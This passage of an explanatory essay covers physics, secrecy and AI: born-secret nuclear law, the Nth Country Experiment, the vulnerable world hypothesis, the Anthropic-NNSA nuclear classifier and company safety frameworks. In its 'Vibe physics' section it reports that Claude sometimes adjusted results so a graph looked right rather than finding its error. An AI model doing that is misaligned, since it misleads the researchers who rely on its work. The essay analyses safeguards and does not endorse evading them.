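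Most government information becomes secret only when an official decides to classify it. *AI "Born Secret"?*, from Princeton's centre for technology policy, explains that Restricted Data is classified from the moment of its creation, no matter who creates it or how. So a physicist with no government ties who worked out part of a weapon's design at home would have produced a secret document. Secrecy News' *Nuclear Secrecy* (2021) called this power "constitutionally questionable" and reported that the government had last used it on private work in 2001.

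The main test of the doctrine came in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a monthly magazine, planned to print an article by Howard Morland about how the hydrogen bomb works. Morland, who campaigned against nuclear weapons, had written the article from unclassified sources. The government asked a federal court to stop publication. It argued that the article would help other countries develop the weapon, and that even Morland's original work could be Restricted Data, according to a column in the New York Law Journal.

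The judge, Robert Warren, temporarily barred publication on 9 March, according to his opinion, *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979). He later made a last-minute request that the magazine censor itself, and when that failed he issued a longer-lasting injunction. MTSU's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* describes the case as one of the few times an American court has blocked a story before publication. While the magazine was appealing, other publications printed similar information. The government dropped the case, the appeals court dismissed it as moot, and the article appeared that autumn. No higher court has decided whether the government may forbid people to publish physics they worked out for themselves.

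According to Princeton CITP, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 may well apply to AI models. If it does, a model's answer to a physics question could be classified before anyone had read it. American law has no such rule for mathematics. The nearest equivalent was a voluntary arrangement in the 1980s under which researchers could submit papers on cryptography to the National Security Agency before publishing them.

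### The Nth Country Experiment

By the 1960s much of nuclear physics was public, and American officials worried about which country would get the bomb next. Between 1964 and 1967 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, tested whether a few physicists could design a nuclear bomb without secret information. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified documents, has released what is known about this test, called the Nth Country Experiment.

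David Dobson and David Pipkorn, both recent PhDs, began in the spring of 1964. Robert Selden joined them a year later, and Pipkorn left in 1966. Their task was to design a weapon that would change a small country's foreign relations even if the country built only a few. They could read anything in the open literature and use the laboratory's computers, but had to avoid classified information. They communicated with their supervisors only in writing, so that nobody's expression could give them a hint.

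The laboratory had planned for one year. The physicists finished their design in December 1966, after about three person-years of work, and it underwent a "hypothetical test" the following April. They learned the result only after their last briefing. According to Dobson, the weapons designer James Frank then told them that their device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as the Hiroshima bomb.

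This is strong evidence that published physics was enough for a workable design on paper. Three years may even be an overestimate, since the team chose the harder of two approaches partly because it was more interesting. Two reviewers at the laboratory remarked that a real government might care more about quick results.

In other ways the experiment made the task easier. Frank said that not just any three physicists could have done it, because these three were in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates. Unlike the scientists of the Second World War, they knew from the start that a bomb was possible, and they had twenty years of later publications to read. They thought their design was credible without a real explosion, but they saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without a real explosion.

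More importantly, nobody built the device. The physicists assumed that their imaginary country already had the necessary workshops and laboratories and could produce the nuclear material. By the project's own estimate, the plants to produce it would cost $60 million, plus about $10 million a year to run, and would need several hundred staff. The verdict also rested on the judgement of experienced designers rather than on a test, and outsiders can't check it because the government still withholds almost all the details. The participants had received security clearances at the start because any design they produced would be secret by law.

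### Knowledge that is not in the textbooks

Livermore's first nuclear tests showed that a design on paper can fail. The laboratory opened in 1952 with full access to the written knowledge of Los Alamos, where the first bombs were made, but its first two tests failed. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013), attributes the failures partly to the staff's ambition to try something new and partly to the fact that they had never built a weapon.

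The missing ingredient was tacit knowledge, which *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) describes as knowledge embodied in people rather than in words, equations or diagrams. In a newspaper article of the same year, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi compared it to riding a bicycle, which most people can do but few can explain. They argued that if all the experienced designers died without training successors, nuclear weapons would in a sense have been uninvented. Textbooks would survive, but anyone who wanted a bomb would have to repeat much of the original learning.

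The evidence includes a mistake by the physicists who started the American bomb project. Wigner advised his colleague Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand people, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

The Soviet Union is an even better test. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet agents a detailed description of an American bomb. Soviet scientists, who included some of Europe's best physicists and had Stalin's full support, still took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. The Soviets spent much of that time building an industry to produce the fissile material, so the delay does not show how much tacit knowledge mattered by itself. Britain, which had sent several scientists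 to Los Alamos, took longer still.

Later programmes had similar trouble. Pakistan reportedly received a bomb's blueprints and enough material for two bombs from China in 1982, but Dennis judges that this hardly accelerated its programme. Libya tried to buy an entire weapons complex, though it is unclear who in the country could have operated it. Iraq was good at buying equipment but still had not produced enough material for one bomb when it was defeated in 1991. Even the United States, after running one of its wartime plants for a year, had enough material from it for only one weapon.

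Dennis concluded that a lack of tacit knowledge slows a weapons programme but does not stop it. Mackenzie and Spinardi also accepted that people willing to take short cuts might put together a crude device fairly quickly. These conclusions are consistent with the Nth Country Experiment, in which Dobson, Selden and Pipkorn showed that a small team could get a design from the literature. The record of actual programmes shows how much work remains after that.

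Tacit knowledge can also become less important over time. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method for copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make the method work, but now laboratories buy a machine to do it. AI could speed up this kind of change if it learned from detailed records of skilled work, as AlphaFold learned from measured proteins. A physics-only system trained on textbooks would have no such records, and one trained on workshop data would have them only for recorded tasks.

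### If bombs had been easy

The difficulty of making nuclear material has probably done more than secrecy to limit the spread of the bomb. This difficulty is a fact of nature that physicists could not have known about when Szilard first thought of a chain reaction. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what would have happened if nature had been different and anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass.

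In Bostrom's story, Szilard discovers this and tries to keep it secret. He cannot persuade other physicists to stop publishing without explaining the danger, and each explanation spreads the idea. Even if Szilard and Einstein then persuaded the American government to ban nuclear physics, expelled students would try to guess the reason, and some would succeed. Scientists abroad would make the discovery independently. Governments would have to confiscate glass and batteries, and many cities would still be destroyed, because among millions of people a few would always be willing to destroy one. Bostrom wrote that "we were lucky that making nukes turned out to be hard."

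Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. Most are white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but one might be black, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Hubinger took the name for his worry about STEM AI from Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, which is roughly that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless governments become far better at preventing it. Bostrom defined devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population. He thought it unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, though he did not claim that it is true.

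The physicist Michael Nielsen supported part of this argument with a calculation in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023). An explosion equal to a thousand tonnes of TNT releases about 4 trillion joules, or roughly a million kilowatt-hours, which would cost about $50,000 as electricity at five cents each. The Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion in 2023 money, so the expense did not come from the energy. Nielsen also thought that the bomb would have seemed absurd to anyone who didn't know the physics. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, said "as an expert in explosives" that it would never go off.

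Experts have also underestimated danger. In 1954 American scientists calculated that the Castle Bravo test would yield between 4 and 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked a contribution to the reaction. The fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Bostrom considered it lucky that the mistake was in this calculation and not in an earlier one, which had correctly shown that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere.

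Nielsen first thought that the laws of physics and a civilisation's existing technology would determine whether an easy route to catastrophe exists, but later came to think this was too simple. He imagined a planet covered in metal dust, with an atmosphere that puts out ordinary fires but not burning metal. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire, and the first chemist to start one might burn the whole surface. The danger comes from a law, the chemistry, combined with a state, the presence of the dust. A physics-only system might work out the chemistry without knowing about the dust, so it could not warn anyone, but the person who received its answer would already know the dust was there.

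The economist Robin Hanson objected in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018) that he had yet to see data showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage, and warned that extreme cases make a poor basis for policy. His objection counts against the claim that danger is steadily rising. It has less force against Bostrom's narrower point, because a black ball could appear without any trend, and researchers cannot tell from earlier draws what colour the next ball will be.

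### Discoveries that led mainly to civilian technology

Fission is only one discovery, and governments developed it during the largest war in history. Other discoveries in physics took very different amounts of time to become useful.

| Discovery | Later use | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays, November 1895 | Medical images, early 1896 | About three months |
| Fission, December 1938 | First nuclear explosion, July 1945 | About 6½ years |
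| Fission, December 1938 | First power station to supply a public grid, June 1954 | About 15½ years |
| Stimulated emission, 1917 | First laser, 1960 | 43 years |

Wilhelm Röntgen announced his discovery of X-rays at the end of 1895, and within weeks doctors were using them to find bullets and broken bones. X-rays spread so quickly because many laboratories already owned the equipment to produce them. They were almost as easy to use as Bostrom's imaginary bomb, and nobody could have kept them secret for long if they had been a weapon. Their effects were mostly good, although careless use burned many early operators and killed some.

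The laser took much longer to develop than the bomb, although it needed far less industry. In 1917, Einstein described stimulated emission, in which light prompts an atom to give off more light of the same kind. For decades hardly anyone tried to build a device that used it, and supermarkets did not begin scanning barcodes with lasers until 1974. Lasers later turned out to have a possible use in producing bomb material, and Bostrom says scientists should avoid research on this use.

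These cases suggest that wartime spending had a lot to do with how soon the bomb followed the discovery of fission. Producing electricity for the public from the same discovery took more than twice as long, and without the war the bomb might have taken much longer too. But even if fission is a poor sample, physics does not look safe, because the time from discovery to use varies widely, and X-rays, with no war behind them, were put to use the fastest of all.

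How much AI could shorten such delays depends on what caused them. A capable system could shorten a delay like the laser's, which lasted so long partly because few people were looking for a use. It could do less to shorten the time needed to build plants and produce material, unless it found an easier method.

Mathematical results can take even longer to become useful. Modern encryption relies on a theorem that Pierre de Fermat stated in 1640, but nobody published an encryption method based on it until the 1970s. In 1940, the year American physicists began to censor themselves, the mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote that nobody had yet found a warlike use for number theory or relativity, and that nobody seemed likely to for many years. He was wrong about both subjects. Relativity explains why fission releases so much energy, and armies now protect their messages with number theory. But Fermat's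 theorem became useful to armies only after other people had built computers and networks, while fission releases energy whether or not such technology exists.

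## How AI developers and governments treat physics today

AI companies and governments restrict a small part of physics, mainly knowledge that could help someone build a nuclear weapon. General language models explain mechanics, quantum theory and reactors to anyone who asks, and the US government is paying for AI to do more physics. In mathematics, Anthropic and OpenAI have withheld methods for weakening some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

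### A filter for questions about nuclear weapons

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. In April 2024 it began red teaming Claude, meaning its experts tried to get dangerous information out of the model. They started with Claude 3 Sonnet and later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic needed the agency's help because much of what makes an answer dangerous is secret by law from the moment anyone produces it, so a company without access to those secrets can't easily tell which answers are dangerous.

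In August 2025 the two organisations announced a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmless and concerning ones much as a spam filter sorts email. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes how they built it:

1. After a year of red teaming, the NNSA drew up a list of signs that a conversation concerns weapons development and not nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a level of secrecy that allowed Anthropic to see it.
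2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
3. Anthropic used examples from the NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial test prompts, some harmless and some concerning.
4. The NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly, Anthropic made improvements, and they repeated the process.

Because the prompts were artificial, Anthropic did not have to show the government its users' conversations. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number of prompts at more than 300.

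The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the weapons prompts and flagged no harmless ones, and 96.2 per cent of its labels were correct overall. Its only errors were missed weapons prompts, so 5.2 per cent of the weapons prompts equals 3.8 per cent of all prompts, which means that about 73 per cent of the test prompts concerned weapons. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless conversations would still have about a one-in-five chance of flagging none of 80.

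Real conversations are very different, because hardly any concern weapons. Suppose 100,000 conversations on nuclear topics include 100 about making a weapon. The classifier would catch about 95 of those 100. If it also flagged 1 per cent of the others, it would add about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than one in ten flagged conversations would be about making a weapon.

The classifier raised false alarms when Anthropic tried it on a share of Claude's real traffic. Events in the Middle East had put nuclear weapons in the news, and the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second program, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless. Anthropic did not publish the number of false alarms. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's red team, whose members did not know it was running.

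Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) described the classifier's purpose as telling a scientist with questions about reactors from a spy looking for weapons secrets. Both may ask about the same physics, such as chain reactions, so the classifier has to consider what the whole conversation seems to be for. That requires some understanding of people, which a physics-only system would lack.

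The filter also leaves the model's knowledge unchanged. Another project at Anthropic came closer to domain restriction by removing information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025) reported that a model's score on questions about such weapons fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, with little effect on its other abilities. Guessing would have scored 25 per cent, so filtering removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing. The remaining two-thirds may have come from documents the filter missed or from general science it was meant to keep. Anthropic removed a small part of several sciences and kept the rest of physics.

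### What the companies' safety frameworks cover

The leading AI companies publish frameworks that set out which abilities would make a model dangerous and how the companies will respond if a model acquires them. The 2026 versions from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google differ in how they treat nuclear weapons, but none restricts physics as a subject.

| Company | Framework | Treatment of nuclear and radiological weapons |
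|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, July 2026 | No threshold of their own. The weapons thresholds cover only chemical and biological weapons |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Included in a shared category, but the safeguards are mainly for biological and chemical threats |
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 2026 | Included in shared thresholds with chemical and biological weapons |

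In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold to its policy for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, according to the policy's version history. The May 2025 edition still covered all four kinds, but Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has separate thresholds for known and new chemical or biological weapons and none for nuclear ones. The policy is only part of the company's approach to safety, and dropping the threshold does not mean that Claude will now help design nuclear weapons.

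Another threshold in the policy could apply to much of physics. It covers AI that can fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, excellent research teams in fields where rapid progress could threaten international security. Anthropic's examples are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI. But for now the company tests only for the automation of AI research, partly because this is easier to assess. It will consider the threshold met if its models could replace its own researchers at a competitive cost, or if they helped double the pace of AI progress. A model that transformed energy research but did little for AI research would meet neither condition.

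OpenAI gives the clearest reasons for paying less attention to nuclear weapons. Its 2025 *Updating our Preparedness Framework* listed nuclear and radiological risks among the company's research categories, for dangers that might become severe but do not yet meet its criteria for close tracking. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that building a nuclear weapon takes fissile material, specialised equipment and a great deal of expertise, much of it classified. The company adds that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and it plans to keep working on the question with national security officials.

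The history of nuclear weapons supports the argument about material and equipment more than the one about classified knowledge. The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment needed only published sources to design a weapon, but they never had to produce the nuclear material. OpenAI's argument would weaken if AI made the plants that produce it much cheaper or easier to run.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a threshold for models that would help people with low to medium resources cause severe harm with any of the four kinds of weapons, and a lower threshold for significant but less severe harm. Since such people could hardly afford to make the material for a nuclear bomb, a model is much more likely to reach these thresholds through biology. A government with a nuclear programme might get more help from the same model, but the thresholds do not cover help to well-resourced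 states.

These documents may soon change. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its main safety framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The immediate reasons, a forthcoming model's ability to attack computer systems and another OpenAI model's break-in at the AI company Hugging Face, were unrelated to physics.

Governments have occasionally set different rules for models trained on different subjects. In 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, but set the threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The order did not lower the threshold for physics models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

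### The push to use AI for physics

On 24 November 2025, Trump signed an executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, and compared the project's urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. He directed the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers and scientific data with AI models that could test hypotheses and automate research. The priority fields included nuclear fission and fusion, quantum information, semiconductors and critical materials. He also asked for a review of robotic laboratories in which AI could direct experiments.

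The NNSA is part of the department, which runs 17 national laboratories, including Los Alamos and Livermore. Anthropic's *Genesis Mission partnership* describes how Claude could draw on fifty years of the department's research to suggest new ideas and find patterns in old data that people may have missed. Anthropic names the nuclear classifier as an earlier result of the same partnership. OpenAI had already agreed in January 2025 to install one of its models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for researchers there and at Livermore and Sandia, the other two weapons laboratories.

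In these projects the government controls who may use a model and where it runs, but does not try to limit what the model learns. This is almost the reverse of domain restriction. The models have already learned a great deal about people from their training, and the laboratories can add physics that the public never sees. This may be sensible if the users are trustworthy and the computers are secure, but it gives none of the protection that Kumar and Garrabrant hoped to get from a system with no model of humans.

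### From a computer's output to a working machine

Specialised AI systems, some of them nearly physics-only, have also produced useful results in physics. The amount of work needed to turn their output into a physical effect varies enormously.

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have separated from their atoms. Fusion researchers hope to produce energy this way, but the plasma is unstable, so operators have to adjust the magnets constantly. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes a neural network that controlled the magnets of TCV, a Swiss tokamak. The network used 92 measurements to set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. It produced several plasma shapes and once held two separate plasmas at the same time.

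The network learned entirely by trial and error in a simulator, then worked on the real machine without further training. Its data contained nothing about people. But unlike the physics foundation models that only predict, it had a goal, because the researchers rewarded it for keeping the plasma close to a target shape. It also acted directly on the world, far too quickly for anyone to approve each action.

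This depended on a great deal of human work. Physicists had already built the tokamak and written a good simulator of it. They chose the target shapes and trained the network to avoid conditions where they knew the simulator was unreliable. Each plasma also lasts only a few seconds, so a mistake could not continue for long. But once the equipment was in place, the network's output took effect without any further human effort.

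A later system learned partly from records of real experiments. *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* (2024) addresses a disturbance that breaks up the magnetic field and can end a fusion experiment. Seo, Kim and colleagues trained one network on past measurements from DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego, to predict when the disturbance was likely. A second network then learned to keep the risk low by adjusting the heating and the shape of the plasma, and it succeeded on the real tokamak. The system could not have learned this from the laws of physics alone, because nobody can yet calculate precisely when the disturbance will begin.

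Gravitational waves are tiny ripples in space and time, which today's detectors measure with laser beams sent along tubes several kilometres long. In *Digital Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2025), Krenn, Drori and Adhikari used a program to search a huge number of possible arrangements of lasers and mirrors. It simulated each one and kept adjusting the best. They published 50 designs that outperformed the best human ones in simulation. Some could let a detector notice certain events across a volume of space up to 50 times larger.

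Building one would be an enormous project, requiring years of engineering and government funding. The researchers also had to study the designs closely to understand why they worked, and could not fully explain all of them. People would have many chances to catch a dangerous mistake in a design like this, whereas a plasma controller's mistake would take effect within a ten-thousandth of a second.

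It matters a great deal whether the necessary equipment already exists and is connected to the AI. The robotic laboratories envisaged in the Genesis Mission would connect more of this equipment, which would speed up physics results and give people fewer chances to intervene.

### Language models in theoretical physics

Some of the best-known physics results obtained with language models need no equipment. In *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026), Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues studied gluons, the particles that hold quarks together inside protons. Physicists describe a collision of gluons by an amplitude, a number that determines how likely the collision is. They had generally assumed that, in the simplest approximation, the amplitude was always zero when one gluon spins the opposite way from all the others.

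The physicists found that the amplitude need not be zero when the particles' directions line up in a special way. They worked it out by hand for up to six gluons, but the formulas were very complicated. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro simplified them, identified a pattern and proposed a short formula for any number of gluons. Another OpenAI model then found a proof in about 12 hours. The physicists checked that the formula satisfied equations that any correct answer must satisfy.

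This is a real advance in theoretical physics, but it is very close to mathematics. The special arrangement can't occur with ordinary particles in ordinary space and time. It requires either complex numbers for the particles' momenta or a hypothetical world with two dimensions of time. Physicists couldn't test the formula in a particle collider, but they don't need to, because it follows from a theory they already accept. They can check a result like this almost as they would check a theorem.

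More ordinary calculations are harder to check. In *Vibe physics* (2026), the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz describes supervising Claude through a calculation about the debris of particle collisions. The work took about two weeks, and he thought a student would have needed far longer. But Claude made mistakes that Schwartz had to find, and it sometimes adjusted its results to make a graph look right instead of looking for the error.

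Kumar and Garrabrant feared this behaviour from an AI with a model of its inspectors, although a careless student who understood little about their supervisor might do the same. Schwartz noticed it because he knew the subject well. A physics-only system could also learn this behaviour if its training rewarded graphs that looked right.

### When mathematics becomes too dangerous to publish

Mathematics, like physics, can produce dangerous results, for example in cryptography, which keeps messages and payments private. In July 2026 Anthropic researchers announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found new attacks on two cryptographic methods, which Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes in detail. One attack seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures that its designers hoped would resist quantum computers. The other worked on a reduced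 version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, with fewer rounds of scrambling than the real one. Neither attack affected any system in use, so Anthropic could publish them without putting anyone at immediate risk.

Later results were more sensitive. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI reported in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the American government first, and withheld their methods and the names of the algorithms. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026). Neither the companies nor the agency saw an immediate threat to the public, and the companies reported that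 newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers were unaffected.

Anthropic's July results affected no system in use, while the December weaknesses were in cryptography that people rely on. Szilard's group made a similar judgement about physics in 1940 when it kept Fermi's measurement secret. But an attack on a working cipher is easier to recognise as dangerous than the result the Berkeley physicists published without connecting it to fission.

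A cryptographic attack may also be quicker to use than a discovery in nuclear physics. Someone who learns how to break a cipher needs no fissile material and may need only a computer and some intercepted messages, although some attacks take far more computing power than anyone has.

Such results are easy to check, which makes this worse. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that anyone could verify the HAWK attack by running the code against a weaker version of the scheme to see if it recovered the secret keys. A thief could test a stolen attack the same way. The improvement against AES was harder to verify because it only made an attack somewhat faster. A formal proof can help in such cases, but experts still have to check that the theorem describes the intended attack, just as physicists have to check the definitions in Lean.

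A mathematics-only system could find such a weakness from a description of the cipher, without knowing that the cipher protects bank accounts. Yudkowsky's provability oracle would offer more protection because it reveals only whether a proof exists, but an attacker could still learn from its answer that a weakness is worth looking for.

### Exemptions for narrow scientific AI

Laws and proposals that make exceptions for scientific AI rarely mention physics. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, exempts AI systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research in any subject. The exemption is meant to protect scientific freedom and avoid holding back research. The Act also excludes systems used only for military or national security purposes, so it would not cover an AI system that a government laboratory used only to design nuclear weapons.

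The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Garrabrant worked, has proposed far tighter limits. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Barnett and colleagues drafted a treaty that would ban training any AI with more than 10²⁴ calculations and have an international agency monitor training that used more than 10²². The agency could make exceptions for safety tests, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other fields that its head considered safe. The draft does not name physics, so the agency would have to decide whether physics was safe enough.

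Many physics-only systems would be too small to need an exception. Training a transformer takes roughly six calculations per parameter for each token. The model that Vafa and colleagues trained on orbits had 109 million parameters and 20 billion tokens, so one pass through its data took about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ calculations, less than 1/700 of the amount at which monitoring would begin. The treaty would matter more for a physics-only system large enough to do general scientific reasoning, though Shah doubted that such a system was possible.

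*Keep the Future Human* (2025), by the cosmologist Anthony Aguirre, proposes rules for AI systems based on how intelligent they are, how many kinds of task they can do, and how independently they act. The rules become stricter as a system becomes strong in more of these properties. A very capable physics model that only answered questions would be strong in intelligence alone. If its developers let it plan and run its own experiments, it would also be strong in independence and face stricter rules, even if it learned nothing about people.
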